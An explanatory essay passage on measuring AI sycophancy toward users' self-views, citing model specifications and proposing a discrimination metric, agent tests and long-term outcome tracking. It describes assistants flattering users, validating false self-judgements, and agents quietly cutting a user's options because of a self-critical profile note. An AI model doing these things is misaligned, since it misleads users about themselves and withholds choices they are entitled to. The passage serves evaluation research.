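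The new version also drops most of the detailed style rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. That suits Ruth if she prefers short answers but could cause trouble if she prefers compliments. On the same day, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI made GPT-6's language less flattering for people who were on the free and Go plans or not signed in, but left the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged.

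*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, says that Claude should be tactful without being dishonest. It counts giving a deliberately vague answer to placate someone as a breach of honesty. Claude should also avoid sycophancy and not encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest.

Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, explained the thinking in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She said telling someone something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them, as long as it isn't harsh, and that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic". That fits the fourth reply to Colin quite well, but it doesn't settle who judges what is in his genuine interest when he and the assistant disagree.

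These documents describe intended behavior. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so someone has to test an assistant to find out how it actually treats Colin.

### What to measure besides satisfaction

A test should include both harsh and flattering self-views, some true and some false. The messages used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues already include beliefs about oneself, and their grading scale runs from strong challenge to explicit validation. But their main measure counts only inappropriate agreement, so a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score, even if it told people with real difficulties that they had none.

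A better measure would be how well the model distinguishes true self-judgements from false ones:

discrimination = agreement with true self-judgements − agreement with false ones.

Suppose a model agrees with 90 per cent of true flattering claims and 80 per cent of false ones, but with only 20 per cent of true harsh claims and 10 per cent of false ones. Its discrimination, the gap between its agreement rates for true and false claims, is only 10 points for both flattering and harsh claims. Whether it agrees depends mostly on whether a claim is flattering and hardly at all on whether it is true. Its 10 per cent rate for false harsh claims therefore looks excellent only when viewed by itself.

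Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 cases in which the model needed to use a memory, so that it couldn't do well by ignoring memory altogether. Tests of self-views need such cases too. These tests can begin with single messages, which take few resources. When Pulipaka and colleagues put 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations, failure rates stayed close to those for single questions.

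Researchers could test an agent by running the same request with and without a self-critical note in the user's profile, then comparing the options the agent offers, the bookings it makes and the invitations it declines. If the note shortens Colin's list of courses from twelve to four, the agent has acted on his self-view, even if its wording is polite.

None of this shows what happens to the user. To find out, researchers would need to compare people's self-ratings with an outside record at the start and again after three, six and twelve months. Colin's guess that he finishes 20 per cent of his projects is 44 points too low. Suppose editors who don't know who wrote Ruth's stories rank them above 60 per cent of submissions, while she thinks they beat 90 per cent, an error of 30 points. If Colin's estimate rises to 50 and Ruth's to 95, their average error falls from 37 points to 24.5, even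 though Ruth has become less accurate.

Self-accuracy can also improve for a bad reason. If Colin's agent keeps him away from anything demanding and he gives up on what is left, his record may sink to 20 per cent, which would match his opinion of himself exactly. Researchers should therefore track what people attempt and how hard it is, as well as how accurately they judge themselves. This would require detailed records of people's lives, so participants would have to consent and be able to withdraw.

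Satisfaction is still worth measuring, but not only right after an answer. The assistant could ask Ruth to rate its comments on the day she gets them and again when the magazine replies four months later. If she rates the praise higher at first but later rates the remark about the second scene higher, developers should give more weight to the later rating.
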